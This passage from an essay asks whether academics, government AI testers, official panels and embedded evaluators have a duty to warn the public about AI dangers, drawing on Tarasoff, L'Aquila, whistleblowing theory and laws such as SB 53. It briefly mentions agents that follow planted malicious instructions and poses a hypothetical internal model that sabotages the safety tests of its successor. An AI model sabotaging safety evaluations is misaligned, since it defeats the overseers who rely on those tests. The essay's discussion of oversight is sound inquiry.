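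Negligence is usually judged by what a reasonable person would have foreseen in the same position. Douglas thinks this standard may be easier to apply to scientists than to the average citizen, because scientists work in close communities and argue about the implications of their research in print, so one can find out what a competent colleague had already thought of. Her best example is the worry, raised well before the first test of a plutonium bomb, that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone on earth. Hardly anyone outside the project could have raised this possibility, which the physicist Hans Bethe investigated and ruled out.

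However, Bethe was checking a danger from his own project, and both of Feinberg's definitions concern people who create risks. A professor who overlooks a danger in a company's AI model did not create it, so she is not negligent in Feinberg's sense. Douglas's argument still implies that being a scientist does not excuse the professor from any duty to warn that other people have. It also implies that we can ask what a competent colleague would have noticed about a danger, no matter who created it.

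Douglas's list of scientists' accepted role responsibilities includes sharing important results, answering valid criticism and reviewing papers, which she calls a "time-consuming and thankless job". So scientists already accept an unpaid duty to look for faults in other people's work. A referee who finds that a paper wrongly calls a model safe must tell the editor. If the model is already in use and the mistake could kill people, it would be strange for the referee to think that telling the editor was enough. But the role responsibilities Douglas describes serve the search for truth and would not oblige the referee to tell anyone else, so that obligation has to come from the general duty to prevent harm.

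### An expert and a non-expert with the same fact

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the atomic bomb project during the Second World War, wrote that scientists have "the competence to warn society about these dangers" and that possessing the scientific method also brings great responsibility. His remarks, from a tribute to Bertrand Russell quoted by Humanists UK, combine several ideas. Expertise might matter because it makes a warning more effective, because it makes ignorance less excusable, or because it creates a duty by itself. Comparing an expert with a layperson who knows the same fact would help separate these possibilities.

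A virologist and a locksmith share a table on a train, where someone has left a company report. It says plainly that a chatbot already on sale gives amateurs working instructions for growing a dangerous virus, and that the company has told nobody. Both passengers read and understand the report.

The virologist's warning would probably be more effective, because she can help the government's safety institute judge whether the instructions could really work. Suppose officials act on one in ten such calls from virologists and one in a hundred from locksmiths. Her call then does ten times as much good on average, and on any view that weighs benefits against burdens, she should be willing to give up more to make it. But the same would be true of a locksmith whose sister ran the institute, since expertise is only one of several things that can make a warning more likely to succeed. The locksmith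 can also do his part easily by handing the report to the virologist and asking her to deal with it, while she has nobody better placed to pass it to.

The political philosopher David Miller calls this kind of advantage capacity. In *Distributing responsibilities* (2001), he treats it as one ground for deciding who must put a bad situation right when several people or countries could. If a bather is drowning, the strongest swimmer on the beach is an obvious choice, although she did not cause the danger. Miller thinks somebody must be chosen because it is "morally intolerable if (remediable) suffering and deprivation are allowed to continue" (quoted in Brooks, 2011, *Rethinking remedial responsibilities*). He was writing about suffering that already exists, but extending the idea to a future danger seems reasonable, particularly when the danger is extinction, since nobody would be left to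 put things right afterwards.

Being able to help is only one of several grounds for a duty. A thesis by Dzah lists six from Miller's 2007 book: having caused the situation, being morally to blame for it, being responsible for the outcome, benefiting from it, belonging to the same community as the victims, and being able to help. A company that releases a dangerous model will often meet four or five of these conditions, while an independent expert may meet only the last. The company therefore has the primary duty to make the model safe, but it does not follow that it also has the primary duty to warn. Being able to warn includes being believed, and a company that sells AI may be less credible than a professor who has no shares in it. The company should still disclose what it knows, but that duty does not make the professor's warning redundant.

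Suppose a locksmith and a virologist on a train both read a report that points to a possible outbreak. If both understand it, neither can plead ignorance, and expertise makes no difference. But if the report contains only a table of measurements, nobody could blame the locksmith for putting it down, because he can't interpret the numbers. The virologist could understand them in a minute. Suppose she glances at the heading, guesses that it may be trouble and goes back to her crossword. If an outbreak follows, she can be criticized in a way the locksmith can't, because she should have known. Expertise therefore helps determine who counts as having good reason to believe in a danger.

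To test whether expertise creates a duty by itself, we have to remove both of these advantages. Suppose the report is in plain words again, and the institute takes tips through an anonymous five-minute form with no questions about qualifications and gives every tip the same attention. Suppose also that neither passenger fills it in. It is hard to see why the virologist has behaved worse than the locksmith. Some readers may feel that she has, but perhaps only because she would be more convincing in real life, or because they imagine that she has sworn an oath or draws a public salary.

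There is a better argument that her training matters in itself. Most of us cannot judge viruses, so we leave it to virologists to watch them and take their calm, unlike a locksmith's, as a sign that all is well. If a profession accepts this trust and the respect that comes with it, it owes the public a warning when that calm is unjustified. This fits Oppenheimer's idea of a collective responsibility and gives the virologist a further reason to fill in the form, though a small one when the locksmith's tip would do just as well.

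The argument is weaker for AI, because the public has not settled on a group of independent scientists to watch for danger, and many of the people best able to do it work for AI companies. But a voter who hears nothing from academics may well conclude that the people warning about AI are cranks or salesmen, and academics who know otherwise have some responsibility for that impression.

### Whether the duty rewards not looking

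Gowers admitted to being tempted not to look, and that temptation is a problem for any duty that depends on knowledge. A professor who reads the published tests of new models acquires an unpleasant duty that her colleague avoids by not reading them.

Douglas notes that Feinberg counts "willful blindness to the magnitude of the risk" as a way of being negligent, though he again has in mind people who create the risk. C. P. Snow, a novelist who had trained as a physicist, made a broader point in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, which describes inventing "comfortable categories" as a moral trap and one of the easier ways of "letting the conscience rust". Experts who say "that isn't my field" can be relying on such a category, even when the statement is true.

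The natural remedy is a duty to investigate when something prompts it, as brown water did for our geologist, since she could not inspect every dam she passes. An expert seems bound to look further when there is a credible sign of grave danger, when looking takes little effort, when her skills make it likely that she will learn something, and when nobody whose job it is has already done it properly. Academics who understand machine learning have had plenty of signs, including Hubinger's warning from inside Anthropic. He may be badly wrong, but such a warning from someone in his position is a good reason to check.

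How much checking is enough will vary. It seems fair to expect a computer scientist to spend a few evenings reading the main safety tests and the best replies from sceptics, but it would be unreasonable to expect her to retrain or abandon her students. If she finishes without a firm opinion, she has met the duty to investigate and has no alarm to raise, though she might still tell people that she looked and could not rule the danger out.

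If we measure an expert against her colleagues, as Douglas proposes, nobody falls below the standard when the whole field ignores a risk. American courts met this problem in the case of the *T. J. Hooper*, a tug that lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey in 1928. A working radio would have brought a storm warning in time, but few tug owners supplied one. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole trade can fall short of reasonable care. Similarly, academics cannot excuse their ignorance of AI risk just because their colleagues share it.

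The duty to investigate reduces the incentive to stay ignorant but does not remove it. Someone who refuses to look may still seem less guilty than someone who looks, becomes convinced and says nothing, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a person refused to look or was too busy. But investigating is usually much less of a burden than warning. Fear of losing her laboratory's funding gives a scientist a serious reason not to speak in public, but it does not excuse her from reading about the risks.

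### Authority from a neighbouring field

Mathematicians are as free as anyone to warn about AI, but it is hard to say how much their being mathematicians should count. Scientists faced a similar question in the 1940s. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Scientists in Public Affairs* reports that they were accused of "pulling rank", as if taking part in the experiments gave them extraordinary authority on the social consequences. Oppenheimer partly agreed, fearing that talk of responsibility could become a cover for the "casual, unscholarly" intrusion of scientists into subjects in which they had neither experience nor knowledge, "nor the patience to obtain it".

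Russell was himself an outsider, trained in mathematics and philosophy rather than physics. In 1955, ten eminent scientists joined him in signing a warning about nuclear war, as he recalled in a Vienna address that is also in *Fact and Fiction*. That warning, *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, sensibly separates assessing the danger, which takes expertise, from speaking out about it, which doesn't. It calls on scientists to meet "to appraise the perils", but the signatories make their appeal "as human beings". In Vienna, Russell conceded that much of what needed doing lay outside scientists' "special competence", and that scientists find it as hard to think politically as politicians find it to think scientifically.

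Mathematicians can divide a warning about AI in the same way. Their credentials support their claims about progress in mathematics, but not an inference from that progress to weapons or a forecast of how governments would react. On those points, a mathematician has to give reasons that any informed reader can check, and tell her audience when she goes beyond her field. She can also take her evidence to a virologist and ask whether virology is likely to go the same way, which is the kind of patience Oppenheimer wanted.

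Many AI researchers, like experts from other disciplines, are speaking from a neighbouring field when they discuss safety. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that ordinary AI research demonstrates what a system can do and rewards good average performance, whereas safety research has to show what a system cannot be made to do, even in the worst case. A researcher may be very good at the first kind of work and have no practice in the second. So if the public should be careful with a mathematician who finds AI alarming, it should be just as careful with an engineer who has built impressive models and finds them safe.

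Testing such people's judgement is a better way to compare them than looking at their job titles. Navaie recommends structured expert judgement, in which analysts also ask the experts questions with known answers and give more weight to the estimates of those who do well. Analysts would not need to decide in advance whether mathematics is close enough to AI. Some mathematicians might forecast AI better than the people who build it, while others might do no better than chance.

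### What the codes ask

Even if expertise by itself adds only a little to the duty, belonging to a profession may add more. The current code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international computing society, was adopted in 2018 and gives computing professionals an "additional obligation to report any signs of system risks that might result in harm". If their leaders do nothing, they may have to blow the whistle, though the code also cautions that capricious or misguided reports can do harm. The mention of leaders suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly of employees.

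IEEE, a society of engineers, revised its code in 2020. Members undertake to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". This commitment is wider, since the danger may come from a system someone else built, although the clause appears under a heading about conduct in professional activities. Both societies hear complaints against their members and can expel them, but an expelled researcher could still work in AI, and a mathematician who belongs to neither society has not agreed to either code.

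Bridgman made his plea at the AAAS's 1946 meeting in Boston, but in 2017 the AAAS issued a statement that took nearly the opposite position. It ties scientific freedom to scientific responsibility, which it defines as a duty to conduct and apply science "with integrity, in the interest of humanity". *Scientific freedom and social responsibility* (Douglas, 2021) describes a broader change of this kind, in which recent statements join social responsibility and freedom of research after people had seen them as opposed for much of the later twentieth century. The AAAS statement addressed scientists in general, attached no penalties and did not mention warnings.

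A declaration of a climate emergency by the ecologist William Ripple and others, published in 2019 with the signatures of more than 11,000 scientists, begins, "Scientists have a moral obligation to clearly warn humanity of any catastrophic threat". This is the duty at issue here, but the declaration gives no argument for it and nobody enforces it. At most it commits the signatories, who could look inconsistent if they understood another catastrophic threat and kept quiet. The word "any" is also too broad, because most ecologists are in no position to warn clearly about AI. *The moral terrain of science* (Douglas 2014) distinguishes minimum demands from ideals, and the responsibilities of individuals from those of the scientific community. Ripple's sentence is much easier to defend as a minimum demand on the community than as one on every scientist.

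AI conferences enforce their own codes when researchers submit papers. NeurIPS, one of the largest, makes authors state whether their research conforms "in every respect" with its code of ethics, and those who answer no must explain why. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), a paper on a method for making AI systems safer, answered yes and mentioned a content warning, a discussion of broader impact and a description of how people had labelled its images. The questions cover only the research in the paper, so an author could answer them all honestly without disclosing a serious danger they knew of in another group's model.

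The newest proposal is a code for AI safety researchers that Navaie put forward in July 2026. Its eight principles include releasing data and code, reporting failures as well as successes, matching every claim to the evidence, and having an independent team try to break any major safety result. None of the eight is an instruction to warn anyone. The code is meant to prevent false reassurance, which seems to be a real problem. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none whose central claim had been independently checked. The sample is so small that the true share of checked papers could be as high as 28%, but even that would be low for a field concerned with catastrophe. Independent experts could do some of this checking, and a safety claim that failed would give them something specific to warn about.

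Navaie also sets out a procedure for results that are too dangerous to publish. A committee may withhold the details, but it must publicly record what kind of material it is withholding, the basic reason, and a date or condition for reconsidering. An expert could similarly disclose that a danger exists without explaining how to exploit it.

It would be a mistake to apply the code's strictest standards to warnings. Navaie wants researchers to examine every claim of safety as though it were false, because wrongly believing that a system is safe could be disastrous. A warning of possible danger is a different kind of claim. For exploratory work, the code requires only that researchers label conjectures, track what they do not know and disclose conflicts of interest, which would be a reasonable standard for early warnings too.

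Adopting the code is voluntary, and Navaie sees why companies may decline. A company that accepted hostile checks of its safety claims would bear costs that its rivals avoided. The remedy would be for conferences, funders and regulators to require these checks.

### Whether codes create duties

Doctors who break their profession's rules can lose the right to practise. AI researchers do not need a licence, so their professional codes rely on consent. Someone who joins the ACM or IEEE agrees to its code, and because promises create duties, so does this agreement. But suppose two researchers discover the same grave danger, and one is an IEEE member while the other has let her membership lapse. Hardly anyone would think the lapsed member was free to say nothing. Most of her duty must therefore exist without the code, which in such cases mainly records a duty that researchers already have.

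A written code still helps because it can make a vague duty more definite, for instance with a rule that employees raise a risk with their leaders before going outside the organization. An employee whose manager wants her to stay quiet can point to the code. A code also makes it harder to claim ignorance, since an IEEE member can't plausibly say she didn't know that engineers should disclose dangers.

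Professional codes would account for more of the duty to warn if AI researchers needed a licence. The public would then have an identifiable group to rely on, as it does with doctors, and would find their silence more reassuring than it now finds the silence of professors. Licensed researchers would also have accepted that reliance as a condition of doing the work. An AI researcher can now leave every professional society and keep her job, and a mathematician who has never joined one can still have a duty to warn.

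## Government institute staff, official panels and contracted evaluators

Researchers can easily leave a professional society, but people whom a government or company has engaged to look for danger have a stronger obligation. They have accepted the task, others rely on them to do it, and they see evidence that a mathematician never will. Most have also promised to keep that evidence confidential, so their duty to warn can conflict with limits on whom they may tell. Courts have already faced this conflict in a Californian murder case and after an Italian earthquake.

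### A therapist's patient and an earthquake commission

Tatiana Tarasoff's parents alleged that in 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore of the University of California's hospital in Berkeley, that he intended to kill their daughter, according to the court's account in FindLaw's *Tarasoff v. The Regents of the University of California*. Moore had the campus police detain Poddar, but they released him because he seemed rational, and Moore's superior then ordered that nobody try to detain him again. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months after he had told Moore of his plan.

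American law does not usually require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person, but it makes an exception for someone with a special relationship to either of them. The Supreme Court of California applied that exception to therapists in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). A therapist who concludes that a patient seriously endangers someone, or should have concluded it by the standards of the profession, must take reasonable care to protect that person. Confidentiality was no defence, because "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". Moore, the psychologist, had not made his patient Poddar dangerous, and Tarasoff, whom Poddar killed, was not Moore's patient, but Moore had a duty to her because of his job as Poddar's therapist. The campus police had also detained Poddar, but the court found that they had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they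 had no special relationship with either of them.

The duty has limits that matter for AI. It overrides confidentiality only as far as the danger requires, so a therapist may have to call the victim or the police but cannot publish the patient's file. It also requires an identifiable potential victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood, without saying which one, and did so within a day of his release. The same court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood. An AI tester who fears an engineered pandemic is in the county's position, because there are billions of possible victims and no specific person to warn.

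Justice Stanley Mosk accepted the *Tarasoff* result only because the therapists had allegedly foreseen the killing. In a separate opinion, which Cetient's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* reproduces, he refused to judge them by what they "should have" predicted because he thought such predictions unreliable. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe are surely no more reliable. Mosk's version looks like a safer legal rule for AI because it would bind experts who have actually concluded there is a danger, without punishing those who looked and were unsure.

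Small tremors had shaken L'Aquila, in central Italy, for months when the Major Risks Commission, a government advisory body, met there on 31 March 2009. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people. In 2012 Judge Marco Billi found seven of the attendees guilty of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Six were scientists and engineers, and the seventh was Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's civil protection department.

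Billi rejected the belief, common abroad, that Italy had convicted scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. According to Science Chronicle (2016), he faulted them for failing to analyse the threat from the tremors and for ignoring a 1995 paper that forecast a major earthquake in L'Aquila by 2015. ZME Science (2015) quotes him calling their work "superficial, approximate and generic". Physics World reports that he also held that they had taken part uncritically in a "media operation" ordered by De Bernardinis's superior.

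The appeal judges rejected this reasoning as "uncertain and fallacious" (judgment quoted in Cartlidge 2015, *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated*) and acquitted the six experts. In November 2015, Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals and upheld the conviction of De Bernardinis, whose sentence the appeal judges had cut to two years. He had incorrectly told the public that the tremors were releasing energy and so making a large earthquake less likely. The prosecution focused on victims who used to leave their houses after a tremor but who, it argued, had stayed indoors because of the reassurance. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that the appeal judges cleared De Bernardinis over 16 of the deaths but not over 13 others.

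Nobody had a duty to predict the L'Aquila earthquake, because earthquakes can't be predicted. But an official can always avoid telling people they are safe when he doesn't know that they are. An adviser who wrongly reassures residents may also persuade them to drop precautions they would have taken had he said nothing. If they do, he has helped to cause the harm.

It is harder to say what the other six owed. The prosecutor pointed out that one of them had asked his colleagues about the energy theory during the meeting and that none had answered. *Appeals court overturns manslaughter convictions of six* reports a speech in which he said they were "an official commission", not "four mates in a bar". The acquittals settled only whether they had committed a crime. A scientist who hears an official misstate her panel's advice has a strong moral reason to correct him, since the public believes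 him partly because she is on the panel.

### Safety institutes

The UK government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute tests advanced models, often before their release and under voluntary agreements with the developers, to inform ministers about what the models can do and how well their safeguards work. It is not a regulator and has no power to stop a release.

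The institute publishes research papers, evaluations of some individual models and, since December 2025, a report on trends in the most advanced AI. In an early account of its methods, it said it would publish only selected results and withhold anything proprietary or sensitive for national security. Developers also control some of what the public hears. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it reported the British and American institutes' findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant".

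The American institute belongs to NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing. CAISI concentrates on foreign AI and on threats to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. That September it published a harsh evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission to test the models, because anyone can download them. An institute that relies on a company for early access to its models could lose that access by publishing similar criticism.

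British institute staff are civil servants, so the Civil Service Code requires them to set out the facts truthfully and not to ignore inconvenient ones when they advise ministers. A tester who leaves an alarming result out of a briefing because the minister wants good news about AI breaks this rule, which doesn't apply to professors. But the Code also forbids civil servants to disclose official information without authority, even after they have left. They can report breaches of the Code to their managers and then to the independent Civil Service Commission. That doesn't help much if the minister has read an honest warning and decided to do nothing, because nobody has broken the Code.

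The Official Secrets Act 1989 goes further by making it a crime for officials to reveal certain damaging information about defence, intelligence or international relations. In 2002 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled in the case of former intelligence officer David Shayler that acting in the public interest is no defence. The Act probably covers only some of the institute's work, but the tests most likely to fall under it, those of whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, are also the most likely to find something worth warning about.

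Most of the time these restrictions do the public little harm. Telling superiors is usually the best warning a tester can give, because ministers, unlike most newspaper readers, can act on it. Institute staff are also in much the same position as Douglas's defence lawyer, and may leave public warnings to ministers as long as ministers give them. If a minister suppresses a finding that many people could die, the arrangement that excused the tester has failed, and her ordinary duty to prevent harm applies again. She may still face prison for acting on that duty, which is a serious reason to try every lawful route first.

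### Official panels

Members of official panels usually keep their own jobs and can still speak in their own names. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, and write an annual summary report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They can also publish shorter papers, as they did with a brief in September 2026.

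Under this mandate, the panel can give a complete warning as long as it does not tell governments what to do. The restriction to existing research limits it more, because it may learn of a danger inside a company only after someone else has published it. Autonomous weapons, which worried the mathematicians who wrote to Nurse, are largely outside the panel's scope.

Forty people who must agree on a text may also settle for a mild one. A member who thinks the text understates a danger is in much the same position as the L'Aquila experts who heard a doubtful theory and did not dispute it. Her name is on the report, so readers will assume she agrees with it. She should at least press for a change, and if that fails she can publish her own view, which a civil servant could not do.

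The EU's AI Act gives more power to its scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI providers. Under Article 90, the panel may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. It may do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's criteria for systemic risk, which bring extra obligations for the provider. The alert must describe the facts, give reasons and name a contact at the provider. The Commission may then demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began in August 2026.

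"Reason to suspect" is a fairly low standard, well short of proof, but "concrete identifiable risk" is more restrictive. A chatbot that teaches amateurs to grow a virus would qualify, but the mathematicians' alarm about the pace of AI would not, because it was not about any particular model. No alert appears to be on public record as of early December 2026. That is weak evidence that the panel has sent none, since alerts go to the AI Office, not to the press.

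Under Article 90, the panel "may" alert the AI Office, so its members have no legal duty to do so. But having this power makes silence harder to excuse morally. A mathematician's letter to an official may go unread, but the panel's alert reaches people who can open an investigation, and its members give up very little by sending it. Even the qualified version of Singer's principle would require them to speak. A member can't send an alert alone, so her duty is to bring the evidence to her colleagues and argue for one.

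### What evaluators may publish

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from the outside evaluator METR access close to that of its own staff. According to a Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, they have company laptops, desks and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, but it may not reveal what Anthropic removed.

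Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that evaluators give the public their reasoned conclusions rather than all the evidence they study, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

The first large test of this idea came on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not only the narrow categories announced in October. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Redaction had mattered less in the spring, when METR studied AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except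 where it notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

METR could still publicly contradict Anthropic, its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

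A warning should include its evidence, and when a company redacts most of that evidence, readers have to trust the evaluator. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the missing material "could accelerate other AI developers" (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White described METR's findings as serious and accepted that the redactions make its work hard to verify. Byrne asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

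White's reason deserves some weight, because a report that helped all rivals speed up their research could add to the danger it describes. But it is a reason not to publish, and Byrne was no longer asking for publication. The reason also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders can't tell which consideration decided the matter.

In November, OpenAI reached agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* allows the company to request redactions and publication delays. The other terms vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence,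 but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

The restriction that could matter most bars Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week project in which the lab will take no payment and its staff will see at least one such model. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the worst behaviour appears in an internal model, Transluce can therefore warn people with authority over OpenAI, but not the people outside the company whom the model might harm.

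Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If so, Goodfire's silence is no reason to feel reassured, because informing the public is only a secondary part of its task.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers consider the programme far short of that. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed its project so much that it might reach no finding on the main questions. Apollo could say this because it had insisted on the right to describe the limits of its evaluation. An evaluator without that right might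 have published a report with little in it, which readers took to mean that there were no problems.

Companies and evaluators are still working out these rules. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Evaluators therefore have some power to negotiate their terms, and their duty to warn begins before they sign a contract. An evaluator who agrees never to tell a government about a grave danger makes it harder to give a warning she may later have a duty to give. Her promise doesn't fully excuse her silence, because she should have refused to make it.

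### When confidentiality gives way

Suppose an evaluator working inside a company finds that an internal model has been sabotaging the safety tests of its successor. She tells her contact, then the executives, then the board's safety committee. The company thanks her but keeps using the model. Her agreement forbids her to publish anything about it.

Even if she owes the company no loyalty, there is a case for keeping her promise. If evaluators break their agreements, companies will stop letting them in, and future dangers will go unnoticed. Justice William Clark argued similarly in his *Tarasoff* dissent that patients who cannot trust their therapists will not confide in them, so violence will increase. There is some evidence that he was right. In 2014, the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states with different laws and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by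 about 5%. A single estimate can easily be wrong, but this one shows that a rule requiring more warnings could leave people less safe.

However, the argument weakens as the danger grows. A therapist who keeps a secret may preserve the trust of hundreds of later patients, but if an evaluator keeps quiet about a coming catastrophe to protect future access, the catastrophe may prevent any future evaluations. Developers also have less excuse than patients for withdrawing their trust, because they can avoid most breaches of confidentiality by acting on what evaluators tell them.

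*Tarasoff* suggests limiting the damage by disclosing no more than the danger requires, to the person best able to act. The evaluator could tell a government safety institute in confidence that a particular test is unreliable, without handing over the model's design. Transluce already treats security flaws that attackers could exploit as a distinct kind of danger. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives developers advance notice of these flaws while preserving Transluce's freedom to publish research in good faith. Advance notice makes sense when the developer can fix the flaw, but much less so when the developer has known for months and done nothing.

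Philosophers of business have tried to say more exactly when an insider must go public. Richard De George developed the standard theory in the early 1980s, partly by asking whether Ford's engineers should have exposed the Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. He thought whistleblowing permissible when three conditions hold:

1. The firm's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
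2. The employee has reported the threat to an immediate superior.
3. The superior has done nothing effective, and the employee has tried every route inside the firm, up to the board.

It becomes obligatory if two more hold:

4. The employee has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. The employee has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the personal risk.

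De George concluded that the Pinto engineers had no obligation to go public. His theory does not require the whistleblower to have done anything wrong, so it extends easily to the evaluator. She meets the second and third conditions, and the first if the sabotage is likely to let a dangerous model through. Her logs probably meet the fourth. The fifth depends on whether a regulator would act. She has a duty to speak if it would, and is otherwise only permitted to.

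De George's fourth condition is hard to apply to AI. It requires evidence of a serious and likely danger, but an evaluator may have good evidence only of a one-in-ten chance that a great many people will die. If she obeys a company's redactions to her report, she also cannot show her proof to an impartial observer, so the company could remove her obligation by censoring the report. It seems better to ask whether her evidence would convince such observers if shown to them, and to treat the redactions as one of the considerations she must weigh against speaking.

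In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), the philosopher Michael Davis argued that the standard theory of whistleblowing treats whistleblowers as people who can prevent harm without suffering too much themselves, yet most suffer badly and prevent nothing. He based the duty on complicity instead. In his account, people must reveal what they know if they learned it through their work as voluntary members of an organisation, the organisation is doing something seriously wrong, and their work will contribute to that wrong unless they speak. They must also be right about the wrong and their contribution to it, and have good reason to believe both.

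Read strictly, Davis's theory gives the evaluator no duty to warn, because she does not belong to the company and has tried to stop the harm. That changes if the company uses her work to reassure people. Suppose she publishes a favourable report on its released models, omitting the internal model as her agreement requires, and the company advertises that independent experts have checked its safety. Her work now helps to hide the danger, much as the commission's standing made De Bernardinis easier to believe. On Davis's view, she has to correct the impression even if she doubts that anyone will act. Resigning quietly is not enough, because the report would still be public.

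Davis explains well why false reassurance creates such a strong duty, but his theory gives the wrong answer about Moore, the therapist. Moore did not belong to any organisation that planned to kill Tarasoff, and his work contributed nothing to Poddar's plan, yet few people would say he was free to keep the plan to himself. De George's approach handles that case better, since Moore knew of a grave harm and a telephone call might have prevented it. An evaluator can have a duty to warn because their work contributes to a grave harm, or because they know of one and might be able to prevent it, and the duty is strongest when both apply.

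### Whom the law protects

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people from their employers, so they help some independent experts much more than others. British institute staff are fairly well protected. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who reveal that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken a law and even if the danger comes from a firm other than their employer. The Act also covers university lecturers. It sets stricter conditions for going to the press than for telling an employer or an official body, and it doesn't protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, such as a breach of the Official Secrets Act.

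The Act also requires a reasonable belief that someone "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". In *Kraus v Penson* (2003), an appeal tribunal took "likely" in another part of the same provision to mean more probable than not. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade would not meet that standard if the catastrophe itself had to be likely. A lawyer could reply that a one-in-ten chance of death already endangers people, just as most of us would say that a badly maintained aeroplane endangers its passengers.

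In the United States, the Whistleblower Protection Act protects federal employees, including those at CAISI, when they reveal "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Courts consider how likely and how imminent the harm is, so a warning about a particular model is more likely to be protected than one about AI in general. The Act does not protect public disclosures that a statute specifically forbids. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to reveal companies' secrets without authority, so a CAISI tester who published a developer's confidential data would be taking a serious legal risk.

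California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the law closest to the subject, but it protects AI developers' own employees. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing or contractually silencing employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. Employees may report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the firm, but the law does not cover reports to journalists.

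METR's six staff at Anthropic do much the same work as those employees and sit in the same offices, but SB 53's protection for employees does not cover them because they work for METR. An earlier version of the bill would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers. Federal trade secrets law helps evaluators a little by letting anyone disclose a trade secret to an official in confidence to report a suspected breach of the law. It does not help an evaluator who finds a grave danger at a company that has broken no law.

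Evaluators are better off under EU law. The EU's whistleblower directive protects contractors and self-employed people as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. It also protects the whistleblower's organisation and counts the early cancellation of a contract as retaliation, so an evaluator who reported such a breach could challenge a developer that cancelled her team's contract. But the directive, too, covers only reports of breaches of the law, or of what the whistleblower has reasonable grounds to believe are breaches. A developer that had broken no rule could let the contract expire and invite a less critical evaluator next time.

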